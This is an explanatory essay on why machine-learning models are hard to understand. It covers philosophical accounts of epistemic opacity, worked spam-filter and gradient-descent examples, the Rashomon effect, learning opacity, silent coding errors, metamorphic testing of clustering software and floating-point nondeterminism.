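# Black-box opacity in machine learning: why it is hard to say how algorithms group data and form categories

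## What is a black box in machine learning?

A black box is a system that people can describe by its inputs and outputs without knowing what happens in between. This definition, from *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, can apply to a transistor, an algorithm or the human mind. MIRI adds that some systems can be inspected but are so complex that they are effectively black boxes. Machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote, produces many systems of this kind. Their builders can read every number inside them but may still be unable to say which properties determine how they sort items.

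This kind of sorting can determine which data scientists get to see. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, the detectors register 600 million collisions each second, and physicists have to discard all but about 100 of them. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel describes a working group there that was considering machine learning for choosing which collisions to keep. The new algorithms were faster than the old ones, but some physicists called the change a nightmare. Nobody could reconstruct from the new algorithms why some collisions counted as interesting and others did not.

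### A spam filter and its parts

A simple email spam filter shows the parts of such a system. Its *input features* are measured properties of a message, such as how often the words "free" and "meeting" occur and whether the sender is in the recipient's address book (1 for yes, 0 for no). Each feature has a *weight*, a number that sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. The simplest filter multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products and marks the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for "free", −0.8 for "meeting" and −2.0 for a known sender, and the threshold is 1. A stranger's message with "free" in it twice scores 2.4 and goes to the spam folder, while the same message from a known sender scores 0.4 and reaches the inbox. The *criterion* is the property or combination of properties that determines which group an item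 falls into, and in a filter with three features it is easy to state.

People write a *learning algorithm* to set the weights rather than choosing them by hand. The algorithm adjusts the weights using example messages that someone has already marked as spam or not spam. One of the oldest such algorithms trains the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958. It leaves the weights unchanged when the filter sorts an example correctly. When the filter lets a spam message through, the algorithm adds a small multiple of each feature's value to that feature's weight, so a missed message containing "free" twice might raise the weight for "free" from 1.2 to 1.4. When the filter blocks a good message, the algorithm subtracts instead. After many passes through the examples, the adjustments stop, and the resulting function, which classifies new messages, is the *model*.

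Creel points out that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the learning produces, called the model. The complaint that "nobody understands the algorithm" may well be true of the model, but it is usually false of the learning algorithm, which may fit on a page and which its programmers fully understand.

A *neural network* puts further weighted sums between the features and the verdict. It consists of layers of simple units, or "neurons". Each unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function allows the word "free" to count towards spam in one context and against it in another. Without it, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the network could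 do no more than the simple filter. The network also has many more weights than that filter. With 10,000 word counts as its input and 100 units in the next layer, it has a million weights between those two layers alone.

Drawing on a survey by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, Creel notes that the deep networks now in use have many more layers, mix units of different types, leave out many of the possible connections and use more techniques against overfitting (learning chance features of the training examples along with the pattern). She judges that these additions increase both performance and opacity, and that the mathematical guarantees available for perceptrons rarely apply to deep networks. It is less clear which of the additions causes the opacity. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, treats this as an open question and asks which of five common properties of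 such networks is sufficient for which of two kinds of opacity.

For each message, the 100 units of that layer produce 100 numbers. Together these form an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the model uses to represent an item. Items that the model treats as similar have embeddings that are close together, so two fraudulent messages can have close embeddings even if they share almost no words. If one of the numbers rises and falls with some property of the messages, such as a tone of urgency, that property is a *learned feature*, which the model came to represent during training without a programmer defining it.

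### Given categories and new ones

The filter described so far performs *classification*. People named the categories in advance and labelled examples of each, and the learning algorithm found a way to tell the examples apart. If the result is opaque, people don't know what criterion the filter uses, but they know what "spam" means and can check the filter's classifications against their own.

*Clustering* starts without labels. An algorithm receives the same messages and divides them into numbered groups according to some measure of similarity. Group 1 may contain receipts and group 2 newsletters, while group 3 holds messages with no evident common trait. People still choose the features and the measure of similarity, and with many methods also the number of groups. But there are no correct labels to check the groups against, so a person looking at group 3 may not know what criterion brought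 its messages together, or whether they form a category worth naming.

### Opaque to whom, and when

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, by the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008), gives the definition from which much of the later debate starts. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every epistemically relevant element of the process at that time. ("Epistemic" means having to do with knowledge.) The condition is easy to meet, because one missing element is enough. Opacity also depends on the person and the time. A mail filter may be opaque to the person whose mail it sorts but transparent to its engineer, and it may later become opaque to the engineer too.

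The third way comes from the word "relevant". Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof in which one reader considers a step part of the justification and another considers it trivial enough to leave out. With the spam filter, a tenant who wants to know why her landlord's message disappeared may be interested in the weight for "rent", but not in the voltages in the processor.

Humphreys then adds a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if it is impossible, given the nature of X, for X to know all the relevant elements. X may be able to overcome ordinary opacity by reading the documentation or taking a course, but essential opacity lasts as long as X's nature stays the same. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. He saw a parallel with large scientific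 collaborations, where no single member understands the whole, but thought the sources of the opacity were very different. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, calls the ordinary notion "weak" and argues that opacity comes in degrees. This view suits machine learning well, because a filter is less opaque to someone who knows its features but not its weights than to someone who knows neither.

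Creel objects to the role of speed in this account. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, yet people understand it well by looking at the record afterwards. Length is a more serious obstacle, since checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who finished would know each step without necessarily knowing how the steps together produce the result. Similarly, a patient reader of a small network can know every multiplication in it but may still lack an account of what the multiplications amount to. What "essentially opaque" can mean for the filter therefore depends on whether the relevant elements are only the single multiplications or also include such an account.

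Humphreys also left open what counts as knowing. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, replace knowledge with justification. They call an algorithm opaque to a person who lacks a justification for its input, its procedure or its output. In their example of face recognition, a user may not know which images the network learned from or what its inner layers compute, or may be sure that two photographs show the same face when the network classifies them as different faces. The last case stretches the meaning of "opaque", because someone who sees that an output is wrong may know exactly how the algorithm produced it.

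*On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) sets a stricter time limit, under which a system is opaque if the responsible decision-maker cannot survey the steps from input to output in a timely manner. By this test, a filter that an auditor could reconstruct in three weeks is still opaque to the administrator who has to release a blocked message this afternoon.

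Part of the disagreement is about what "opacity" means. Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some authors use the word for a property of AI systems and others for the situation of the people who deal with them. Beisbart (2026) sees a choice between using it as an umbrella term for all the difficulties people have with machine learning and using it for one specific problem behind them. For asking how a system forms its groups, it is more useful to define opacity relative to a particular person and a particular question. A system is then opaque to a person who does not know the steps or reasons that matter for how it reached its result. Whether this lack of knowledge matters when the system is reliable is a separate dispute. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán defends a justification that does not depend on the algorithm's inner workings.

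### Secrecy, lack of skill, and mismatch

Humphreys's definition is silent on why a person lacks the knowledge. Jenna Burrell took up that question in "How the Machine 'Thinks'", an article of 2016 in the journal *Big Data & Society*, and distinguished three sources of opacity. (She did not define opacity itself, as the essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* remarks with some annoyance.)

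One source of opacity is deliberate secrecy. The company behind a spam filter may keep its features and weights secret to protect its product or to stop spammers from evading the filter. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity. In *Fair, transparent and accountable algorithmic decision-making processes*, Lepri, Oliver and colleagues (2017) suggest laws that push decision-makers towards open-source systems. They also cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which they read as containing a right to an explanation. They expect powerful commercial and governmental interests to resist. They accept that there are good reasons for some secrecy, such as privacy and the risk that people will game a published rule.

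Another source of opacity is a lack of technical skill. Most people could not read the filter's code even if they had it. To address this, Lepri and colleagues recommend education in computational thinking and independent experts who can advise the people affected by a decision.

Some opacity remains even if both cures work completely, so that the company has published everything and the reader is the engineer who wrote the learning algorithm. She still has to interpret a million weights, which training adjusted in combination to reduce errors. Nothing in that process favoured a rule that she could put into words, such as "pretends to be a bank". Burrell attributes this remaining opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in high dimensions and the way people reason and attach meanings to things, which she illustrated with small programs for recognising handwritten digits and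 spam. A message described by 10,000 word counts, for example, is a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions, and the model draws a boundary through that space. People reason with a handful of factors at a time, and prefer factors that have names.

The main approach to the mismatch that Lepri and colleagues describe is to use a different model that is easier to interpret but may be less accurate. This does not make the original model any easier to understand. They also describe *post-hoc explanations*, in which a separate method explains a model's output after the fact. These let people keep the opaque model and its accuracy, but may not show how the model actually arrived at the output. Secrecy and lack of skill cause opacity in Humphreys's ordinary sense, because the person could come to know how the model works. The mismatch may be a case of essential opacity, but Burrell shows only that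 reading the weights does not reveal the rule, and some other method might reveal it.

### What a person would need to know

Creel considers only the opacity that remains when skilled people have full access to a system. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what these people would know. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Improving one sometimes improves another, but none guarantees the others.

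Two companies might publish the same short formula for scoring messages in a spam filter, but implement it in different programming languages and structure their programs differently. A customer who reads the formula can work out any score by hand, and so has functional transparency, without knowing how either program calculates it.

Creel uses a small neural network as an example of structural transparency on its own. Someone with the weights and an input can trace the response of every unit and predict the classification, and in that sense knows how the code operates. But they may be unable to say why the network got the answer right, or how much each unit contributed to it.

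A person can also have run transparency without the other kinds. An administrator might find in the logs that one night's messages arrived in a character encoding that the program read as blank, so every word count was zero and all the spam got through. She knows what went wrong in that run, though she has never seen the weights or the code. Conversely, a person can know the formula and the code but not the data. Creel's example is the scores that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will offend again. If a score relies on prior arrests, and the police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the score will reflect that skew, and inspecting the algorithm or the code won't reveal it.

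Maintenance is a fourth point at which people lose knowledge of a system. Programs change after their release, and many of the changes are kludges, local fixes that make the software work for no principled reason. Creel discusses kludges in climate models, which grow by accretion, and counts them as an obstacle to functional transparency. The phrase "at time t" in Humphreys's definition gives a reason to treat maintenance separately, since a person can know every relevant element of a system and then stop knowing it merely because the system has changed. Lepri and colleagues describe an extreme form, models that update themselves after each decision. If a spam filter adjusts its weights whenever a user presses "not spam", any published description of it is soon out of date.

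These kinds of knowledge correspond roughly to the stages of a system's life.

| Stage | What happens | What a person may fail to know | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | People choose the task, the features and the learning algorithm | Which rule leads from input to output (functional) | Why these words together count as spam |
| Coding | Programmers turn the algorithm into software | How the code carries out the rule (structural) | How a ready-made routine counts words |
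| Execution | The program runs on a machine with actual data | What happened on this occasion (run) | That a batch of messages arrived as blanks |
| Upkeep | People patch the software, or the model updates itself | Whether earlier knowledge still holds | Which weights changed since last month |

Machine learning departs from this scheme in one respect. Designers of ordinary software choose the rule before anyone writes code, whereas designers of a learned filter choose only how it will learn. The training run, which is an execution, produces the rule. A gap in functional knowledge can therefore arise during execution rather than design.

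## Why can the weights be read and the rule not be stated?

The designers of a learned filter make many decisions before it has any rule. They collect and label the examples. They fix the *architecture*, meaning the number of units and the connections between them, which limits the functions that training can produce. They choose a *loss function*, which measures the gap between a prediction and the correct label as a number that training should reduce. They also choose how to draw the starting weights at random. An optimisation procedure then finds which properties of a message the finished filter will use, since none of these decisions settles that.

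### One training step

The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeats a short cycle. It takes a labelled example, computes the model's prediction and measures the loss. It then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased a little, and moves the weight a small distance in the opposite direction. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the adjustment of a single weight as an equation, which amounts to this:

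new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

The learning rate is a small number that the designers choose, and the slopes for all the weights together form the *gradient*.

Suppose the three-feature spam filter, with its weights of 1.2 for "free" and −0.8 for "meeting", should score spam as 1 and good mail as 0, and the loss is the squared difference between the score and the target. A colleague writes "Are you free for a meeting?" from a new address. Her message scores 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the loss is 0.16. In a weighted sum, the slope of the loss for each weight is twice the error times the value of the feature. The slope is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 for each of the two words, and zero for the known-sender feature because the address is new. With a learning rate of 0.1, both word weights fall by 0.08, to 1.12 and −0.88. The same message would now score 0.24, with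 a loss of 0.0576.

"Free" and "meeting" receive the same correction because each occurred once in the message. A person would notice that "free" here means "available", not "at no charge", but the calculation doesn't take meaning into account. In a network with several layers, the slope for an early weight also depends on everything between that weight and the output. Backpropagation computes this slope by working back from the error, layer by layer. Training still follows the same cycle of prediction, error, gradient and adjustment, and may repeat it millions of times.

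The training cycle doesn't reward rules that people can understand. The weights affect the loss only through the predictions, so two sets of weights that give the same predictions have the same loss, even if only one follows a rule that fits into a sentence. The loss also doesn't distinguish causes from mere correlations. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This matched the data because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

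Designers can add a term to the loss function that favours simpler models. The lasso, for example, penalises the total size of the weights in a linear model, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The resulting list of features is shorter and easier to survey, but those features may not together form a concept that people have a name for.

### Burrell's digits and spam

One of Burrell's two demonstrations of what this kind of training produces is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Each image has 8 by 8 pixels, so the network has 64 input features, with a layer of 25 hidden units between the input and the output. Every hidden unit has one weight for each pixel, and a picture of those 64 weights shows which parts of the image the unit responds to. The units match no strokes that a person would name, such as the horizontal bar and slanted stroke someone would probably mention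 when explaining how to recognise a 7.

A little algebra shows why training has no reason to find such strokes. Imagine one unit that measures the bar, *b*, and another that measures the slanted stroke, *s*. Replace them with units that measure *b* + *s* and *b* − *s*. Leaving aside the non-linear function, the next layer can recover *b* by adding the two numbers and halving the total, and *s* by subtracting and halving. The predictions can therefore stay exactly the same, although neither unit now measures a stroke. There are endlessly many such mixtures and only a few arrangements in which each unit has a nameable job. (Units that respond to several unrelated things are also common in large language models.)

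When Burrell trained the network again on the same data, she got different units, but this alone does not prove that the network had learned a different rule. If training produced the same 25 units in another order, every weight would be in a new place and the network would still compute the same function. To find out whether two networks use different criteria, someone has to compare how they classify particular images.

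The other demonstration is a linear spam filter with no hidden layer. It assigns a single weight to each of 1,899 words. The weight for "our" is 0.500810, and the weight for "Nigeria" is −0.001861. "Our" therefore counts about 270 times as much as "Nigeria", which counts slightly in the message's favour. Many people would look for "Nigeria" first, because of the notorious letters that promise a share of a fortune held there, and would see nothing suspicious in "our".

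Burrell also took a message that the filter had classified as spam and removed the mentions of money and the word "please", which changed the verdict. This does not show that the filter had blocked the message because it asked politely for money, since removing other words might also have changed the verdict. Suppose a message contains five listed words that contribute 0.3 each, and the threshold is 1. The total is 1.5, so the message is spam. Removing any one word leaves 1.2, which is still spam, but removing any two leaves 0.9, which is not. No single word is responsible. An experimenter who removed one pair and saw the verdict change would have learned something true about the filter, but removing any of the nine other pairs would have had the same effect.

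A list of words ranked by weight has the same weakness. It also describes the filter as a whole, so the word at the top may not occur in the message in question. A list of only the words in that message gives the exact contribution of each one, but a total made up of "our", "please" and 60 other small amounts is not the kind of reason the sender could dispute. The filter contains nothing that corresponds to fraud, only words that were more frequent in the spam it learned from, so the list cannot show that the message looked like an attempt at fraud, which is the explanation she might expect. The filter's rule is fully known and fits on a few pages, but it has no human meaning.

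### Lipton's two tests

In his article, Lipton complained that researchers called models "interpretable" without explaining what they meant. He split transparency into separate requirements, which help identify what is missing in each of these cases. *Simulatability* requires that a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Decomposability* requires that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Researchers still use these distinctions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can step through them.

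Lipton admits that "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, but he thinks that human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. Burrell's digit network needs 64 × 25 multiplications to get from the pixels to the hidden units and another 25 × 10 to reach the ten digits. At ten seconds each, these 1,850 multiplications would take a little over five hours. The spam filter needs only 80 additions for a message with 80 listed words. Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for a single prediction. In a decision tree, where each answer leads to the next question, 20 yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million cases. A person could follow one case through such a tree in a few minutes but could not survey the whole tree.

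Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature. A compact neural network may be more transparent than a very deep tree. But stepping through the calculations of a digit-recognition network does not explain why an image counts as a 7, because the network is not decomposable. For example, the weight that connects the pixel in row 5, column 3 to hidden unit 12 has no plain description. Doing all the multiplications gives a person only what Creel calls structural transparency.

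The spam filter seems to pass both tests, since every weight belongs to a familiar word, but each weight also depends on the other features in the model. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. This is probably because vulnerable people get vaccinated more often. If no other feature identifies them, vaccination does, and it appears to raise the risk. Once the designers add age, the weight can turn negative. Similarly, the weight of 0.500810 for "our" depends on which other 1,898 words are on the list, and it might be quite different on a longer list. It shows how much "our" counts in this model alongside those words, not how strongly the word by itself indicates spam.

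### Equally accurate rules

High accuracy does not show which criterion a model uses. Suppose a mailbox has 100 messages and two easy-to-understand filters. Filter A blocks every message with the word "prize", and filter B blocks every message from an unknown sender.

| Messages | Contains "prize" | Unknown sender | Actually spam | Errors of A | Errors of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | yes | yes | 45 | 0 | 0 |
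| 45 | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | no | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | no | yes | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each filter makes five errors on the 100 messages, so both are 95% accurate. They disagree on ten messages and agree on the other 90 for different reasons. Filter A lets through a landlord's message from a new address, but filter B blocks it. If training happened to produce B, the tenant can find out exactly why the message was blocked, but nothing in the 100 messages explains why the filter relies on the sender rather than the word "prize".

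The statistician Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. His simplest illustration is a linear equation that may use only five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Breiman found the same with other models. He once trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and the runs ended in 32 distinct solutions with about the same error on test data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, draws the consequence that statisticians could not determine which of the good models had generated the data. (A large stock of equally good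 models may also include a simple one, which is part of her case for using interpretable models.)

Later work made the idea precise by defining the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model of a given type whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest that type achieves. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which applies the definition to predictions of reoffending, notes that listing the whole set is generally infeasible and that a model picked from it at random may discriminate far more than the least discriminatory one. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of an applicant whom one model refuses a loan but an equally accurate model would approve. That applicant has reason to doubt that the refusal was objective, even if the bank publishes the model and explains it perfectly.

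In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested how much equally accurate networks differ in practice. They used five datasets, including one of handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels, the same size as Burrell's. For each dataset they trained pools of 100 networks. The networks in a pool differed only in their random starting weights, only in the order of the training examples, or only in which units the training procedure randomly switched off at each step. The digit networks reached an average accuracy of 95% to 96% in all three kinds of pool.

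Apicella and colleagues measured disagreement as the share of test items that at least two networks in the Rashomon set classified differently. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, this share reached about 50%, although all the networks were close to 86% accurate. Two networks that are each wrong on 14% of the photographs can disagree on at most 28% of them, because at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. The share reached 50% because the comparison included as many as 100 networks, and a photograph counted if even one network differed from the rest. On several of the datasets, most items got the same class from nearly all the networks, and the disagreement was concentrated in a minority of cases.

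Apicella and colleagues' most direct comparison of criteria used pairs of networks that assigned the same item to the same class. For each network, they used methods that score how much every input feature contributed to the prediction, then counted how many of the highest-scoring features the two networks shared. On the digits and the other datasets without photographs, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest. The starting weights are random numbers with no connection to handwriting, yet they seem to affect which pixels a network uses to recognise a 7. Apicella and colleagues caution that scoring methods can disagree even about a single network, so a low overlap is evidence of different criteria but not proof. Their networks were also small, and they did not test whether the pattern holds for larger ones.

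Multiplicity is a different problem from the missing meaning in Burrell's spam filter. Filters A and B both have clear criteria, but the data don't determine which filter to choose. A better description of the chosen filter would not give a reason for choosing it over the other.

### The learned function and the learning process

The influence of the starting weights suggests that training itself may be another source of opacity. Stein and Raidl distinguish *prediction opacity*, where people do not know which real-world patterns the finished model contains, from *learning opacity*, where they do not understand how the weights develop during training, for instance why one run converges quickly and another not at all. They argue that training is a complex system in the scientific sense, as weather and ecosystems are, and that three properties of such systems make it hard to understand.

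One property is sensitivity to initial conditions. Stein and Raidl cite 2010 experiments by Glorot and Bengio in which two ways of drawing the starting weights led to test errors up to 12% apart. Another property is feedback. The gradient depends on all the current weights and determines how each one changes, and the changed weights produce a new gradient. As a result, researchers usually have no manageable formula for the path of the weights and must rely on experiments, where it is hard to generalise from a limited number of runs. The remaining property is sensitivity to context, here meaning the training data. In 2017 work by Koh and Liang, a change too slight to see in a single training image reversed a model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

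Stein and Raidl themselves point out a limit to the analogy with nature. Meteorologists never know the present state of the atmosphere exactly, so small errors ruin their forecasts. Researchers who train a network know its starting weights, its data and its learning algorithm, so they have a complete description of the process. Stein and Raidl argue that these researchers still lack *pragmatic* understanding, the ability to foresee the broad consequences of a choice without carrying out the whole calculation. They leave open whether sensitivity to the data also prevents researchers from finding explanations that hold across many datasets.

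Their evidence for sensitivity compares different methods of drawing the weights, because they think the method matters more than the exact values. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested the exact values in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network to a certain point, copied it, changed the copy very slightly, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the two networks to different solutions, but the same change later in training was not. The exact values can therefore matter a great deal to which rule a network learns, even if they make little difference to accuracy.

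The same experiments also weaken Stein and Raidl's conclusion that damping these properties would fundamentally alter how machine-learning systems learn, and that some of the opacity may therefore be irreducible. Kwok and colleagues made training less sensitive with ordinary measures, such as wider layers and a longer initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually. These measures left gradient descent unchanged, though they did not remove the sensitivity near the start. In a textbook case of chaos, the distance between the two networks would also have grown exponentially, but it did not. Glorot and Bengio, for their part, explained why some starting weights hinder training. Those weights push many units into a range where their output hardly changes, so the weights connected to them hardly move. Designers can use that knowledge to choose better starting weights.

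Feedback alone cannot explain learning opacity, because feedback also occurs in models whose training people understand well. In the three-feature spam filter, the correction for "free" depended on the total score and therefore on the weight for "meeting". Yet Lipton notes that training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution. This requires that no feature duplicates another. If "prize" and "winner" always occurred together, a filter could divide the same total weight between them in any proportion. Feedback may well make learning opaque in combination with non-linear units, but then the non-linearity is part of the cause.

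A learning process and the model it produces can each be opaque without the other, even if Stein and Raidl are right to expect that a better understanding of learning will most likely help people understand the finished model. Burrell's spam filter is linear and its training is fairly well understood, but nobody can turn its 1,899 weights into a reason for its decisions. A decision tree can be easy to understand even when the learning that produced it is opaque. Breiman found that removing a random 2% to 3% of the training data could give him a quite different tree with almost the same error, yet he gave trees an A+ for interpretability. He once showed a large tree to a group of judges in Colorado to explain delays in criminal cases, and they understood it well enough to blame their colleagues in one district.

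The case for irreducible opacity is weaker still if people do not need to follow every weight. Stein and Raidl themselves give the example of a predator-prey model in which nobody can write down a useful formula for each animal's fate, but two equations describe how the populations rise and fall. They suggest looking for a similarly coarse description of neural networks. Yet they also write that the search for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable models from the outset, "might be a pipe dream". A coarse description of training or of the finished model would be one of those ways, and their argument gives no reason to think that no such description exists.

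## How do code, hardware and maintenance hide the causes of a result?

Even a complete description of the rule a model has learned would not explain every result, because results also depend on software that other people wrote, how the hardware rounds numbers, and any recent changes engineers have made. A spam filter with three well-understood weights can still wrongly block a landlord's message because a routine counts words in a way its programmer did not expect, and someone who examined only the weights would find nothing wrong.

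### Silent errors in code

Programmers rarely write every step of a program themselves. They call library functions, which are ready-made routines whose default settings they may never look at. Creel gives the example of the integration functions in the programming language Python, which accept several types of data but may not treat each type as the programmer expects. When that happens, the function returns a number from a different calculation than the one she intended, without any warning. She is unlikely to find this *silent error* by reading her own code line by line, because every line is what she meant to write.

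One way to find such errors is to write the program twice. The Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe, did this for the calculations that connect its observations with cosmological theory. *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (Krause et al., 2017) describes two independent pipelines, CosmoSIS and CosmoLike, that implement the same equations. For the distribution of matter, CosmoSIS uses a standard software package called CAMB, and CosmoLike uses another called CLASS.

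The first few rounds of comparison "uncovered actual coding errors". The team then had to track down smaller discrepancies in numerical details, such as the accuracy of an integration or how a program filled the gaps between entries in a look-up table. The team compared intermediate results as well as final ones, and varied each of 27 parameters while holding the other 26 fixed. The remaining difference was far smaller than the survey's statistical uncertainty.

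Creel uses this case to show that silent errors can persist even in popular scientific software, and she says that comparing CLASS with CAMB revealed them. Krause and colleagues do not say that either package was at fault. They compared whole pipelines, so the errors may have been in the surrounding code.

Agreement between two programs does not prove that both are right. CAMB and CLASS use the same fitting formula for how matter clumps on small scales, so an error in that formula would have affected both pipelines. Comparing the pipelines can reveal errors only because they solve the same equations and should agree. Two neural networks that learned the same task can disagree about an item even if neither contains a coding error, as many of Apicella and colleagues' networks did.

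### Testing clusters without a correct answer

Clustering makes the problem harder because there may be no correct output to compare with. In such cases, software testers can use *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether outputs relate to one another as they should. For example, a tester may not know the sine of an angle *x*, but she knows that sin(*x*) equals sin(π − *x*). If a program gives clearly different values for the two, it is faulty.

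In *METTLE*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to six clustering programs in Weka, an open-source collection of machine-learning software. They tested 11 relations that an ordinary user would expect to hold, such as that listing the same points in a different order should not change the groups. For most of the tests, they generated between 50 and 200 points with two features, arranged in three compact groups. In each trial, they ran a program on the points, changed the data and ran it again, and they counted a violation if even one point ended up in an unexpected group. They ran 100 trials for each relation and kept the program's random seed fixed, so new random numbers could not explain the differences.

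The table gives the number of violations in 100 trials for some of the relations, and in the last row how many of the 11 relations each program violated at least once. (One or two of the relations did not apply to some of the programs.)

| Change to the data | k-means | x-means | EM | Agglomerative | Farthest-first | Density-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New order of the points | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 8 |
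| Rotation of the axes | 57 | 54 | 9 | 47 | 91 | 61 |
| Equal scaling of both axes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra points near the centres | 7 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 95 | 28 |
| A distant outlier | 11 | 12 | 39 | 0 | 92 | 10 |
| Relations violated, out of 11 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The number of violations does not measure how much the groups changed. Farthest-first, which picks widely separated points as group centres, violated the order relation in 90 trials, but on average only about 7% of the points changed groups. K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest centre and then recalculates the centres, violated it in only five trials, but in two of those nearly half the points changed groups because the new order had given the program different starting centres.

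The rotation row is the most surprising, because k-means groups points by distance and rotating the data does not change the distances between them. Xie and colleagues found the main reason for the effect in Weka's source code. Before it measures any distance, the program rescales each feature so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Rotation can change the range of each feature, so the distances after rescaling can change too.

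Suppose four points lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 units wide and 1 unit high, with its sides along the axes. Rescaling turns the rectangle into a square, so each corner is 1 unit from both of its neighbours. If someone first rotates the rectangle by 45 degrees, its points span the same range on both axes. Rescaling then shrinks everything equally, and each corner is about 1.13 units from one neighbour and 0.28 from the other, so one is still four times as far away. A k-means program could therefore group the corners differently depending on whether the rectangle was rotated first, although rotation doesn't change the distances between the points.

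The EM program, which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each group, has the same problem because in Weka it first runs k-means ten times and starts from the best result. A textbook description of EM would not lead a user to expect this. The zeros for scaling also make sense, since rescaling removes any common factor. The density-based program probably rescales the data too, because it looks for neighbours within a fixed radius, and multiplying every coordinate by 5 would otherwise have emptied many of those neighbourhoods.

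Xie and colleagues were testing users' expectations, and they say that a violation need not be a fault in Weka's code. Rescaling is often sensible, because without it an income in dollars would outweigh an age in years. But Weka's k-means still differs from the textbook version that a user may know. (Routines that resize photographs can cause a similar mismatch in the inputs of an image classifier.) The exact rates apply to one old version of Weka and to artificial data with tidy groups. Real data often have more points near the borders between groups, where most of the smaller changes occurred.

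### Rounding and other people's requests

The same code can also give different results from one run to the next. Creel mentions telescopes carried by balloons, in which cosmic rays flip single bits and corrupt the data. The telescopes' designers use special circuits to detect and repair the flips. Rounding is a much more common cause of different results.

Computers store most fractions as *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. This makes the result of an addition depend on its order. Writing 1e20 for a 1 followed by 20 zeros, a computer calculates:

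(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the common 64-bit format, the numbers a computer can represent near 1e20 are 16,384 apart, so 0.1 + 1e20 rounds to 1e20.

A spam filter might round every sum to three significant digits and block any message whose total exceeds 100.5. Suppose one message has four contributions to its total: 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If the filter adds them one at a time, rounding keeps the total at 100 and the message gets through. If the filter adds them in pairs, the first pair rounds to 100 and the second gives 0.8. Their sum, 100.8, rounds to 101, and the filter blocks the message.

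Parallel hardware divides long sums into blocks so that many parts of a chip can work at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size and order of these blocks can change with the size of the *batch*, the set of requests that a server processes together. One person's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the same time.

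In a language model, rounding differences can change whole paragraphs. The model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and scores every possible next token. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. But if two tokens have nearly equal scores, rounding can decide which one the software picks, and the model then calculates every later token from different preceding text.

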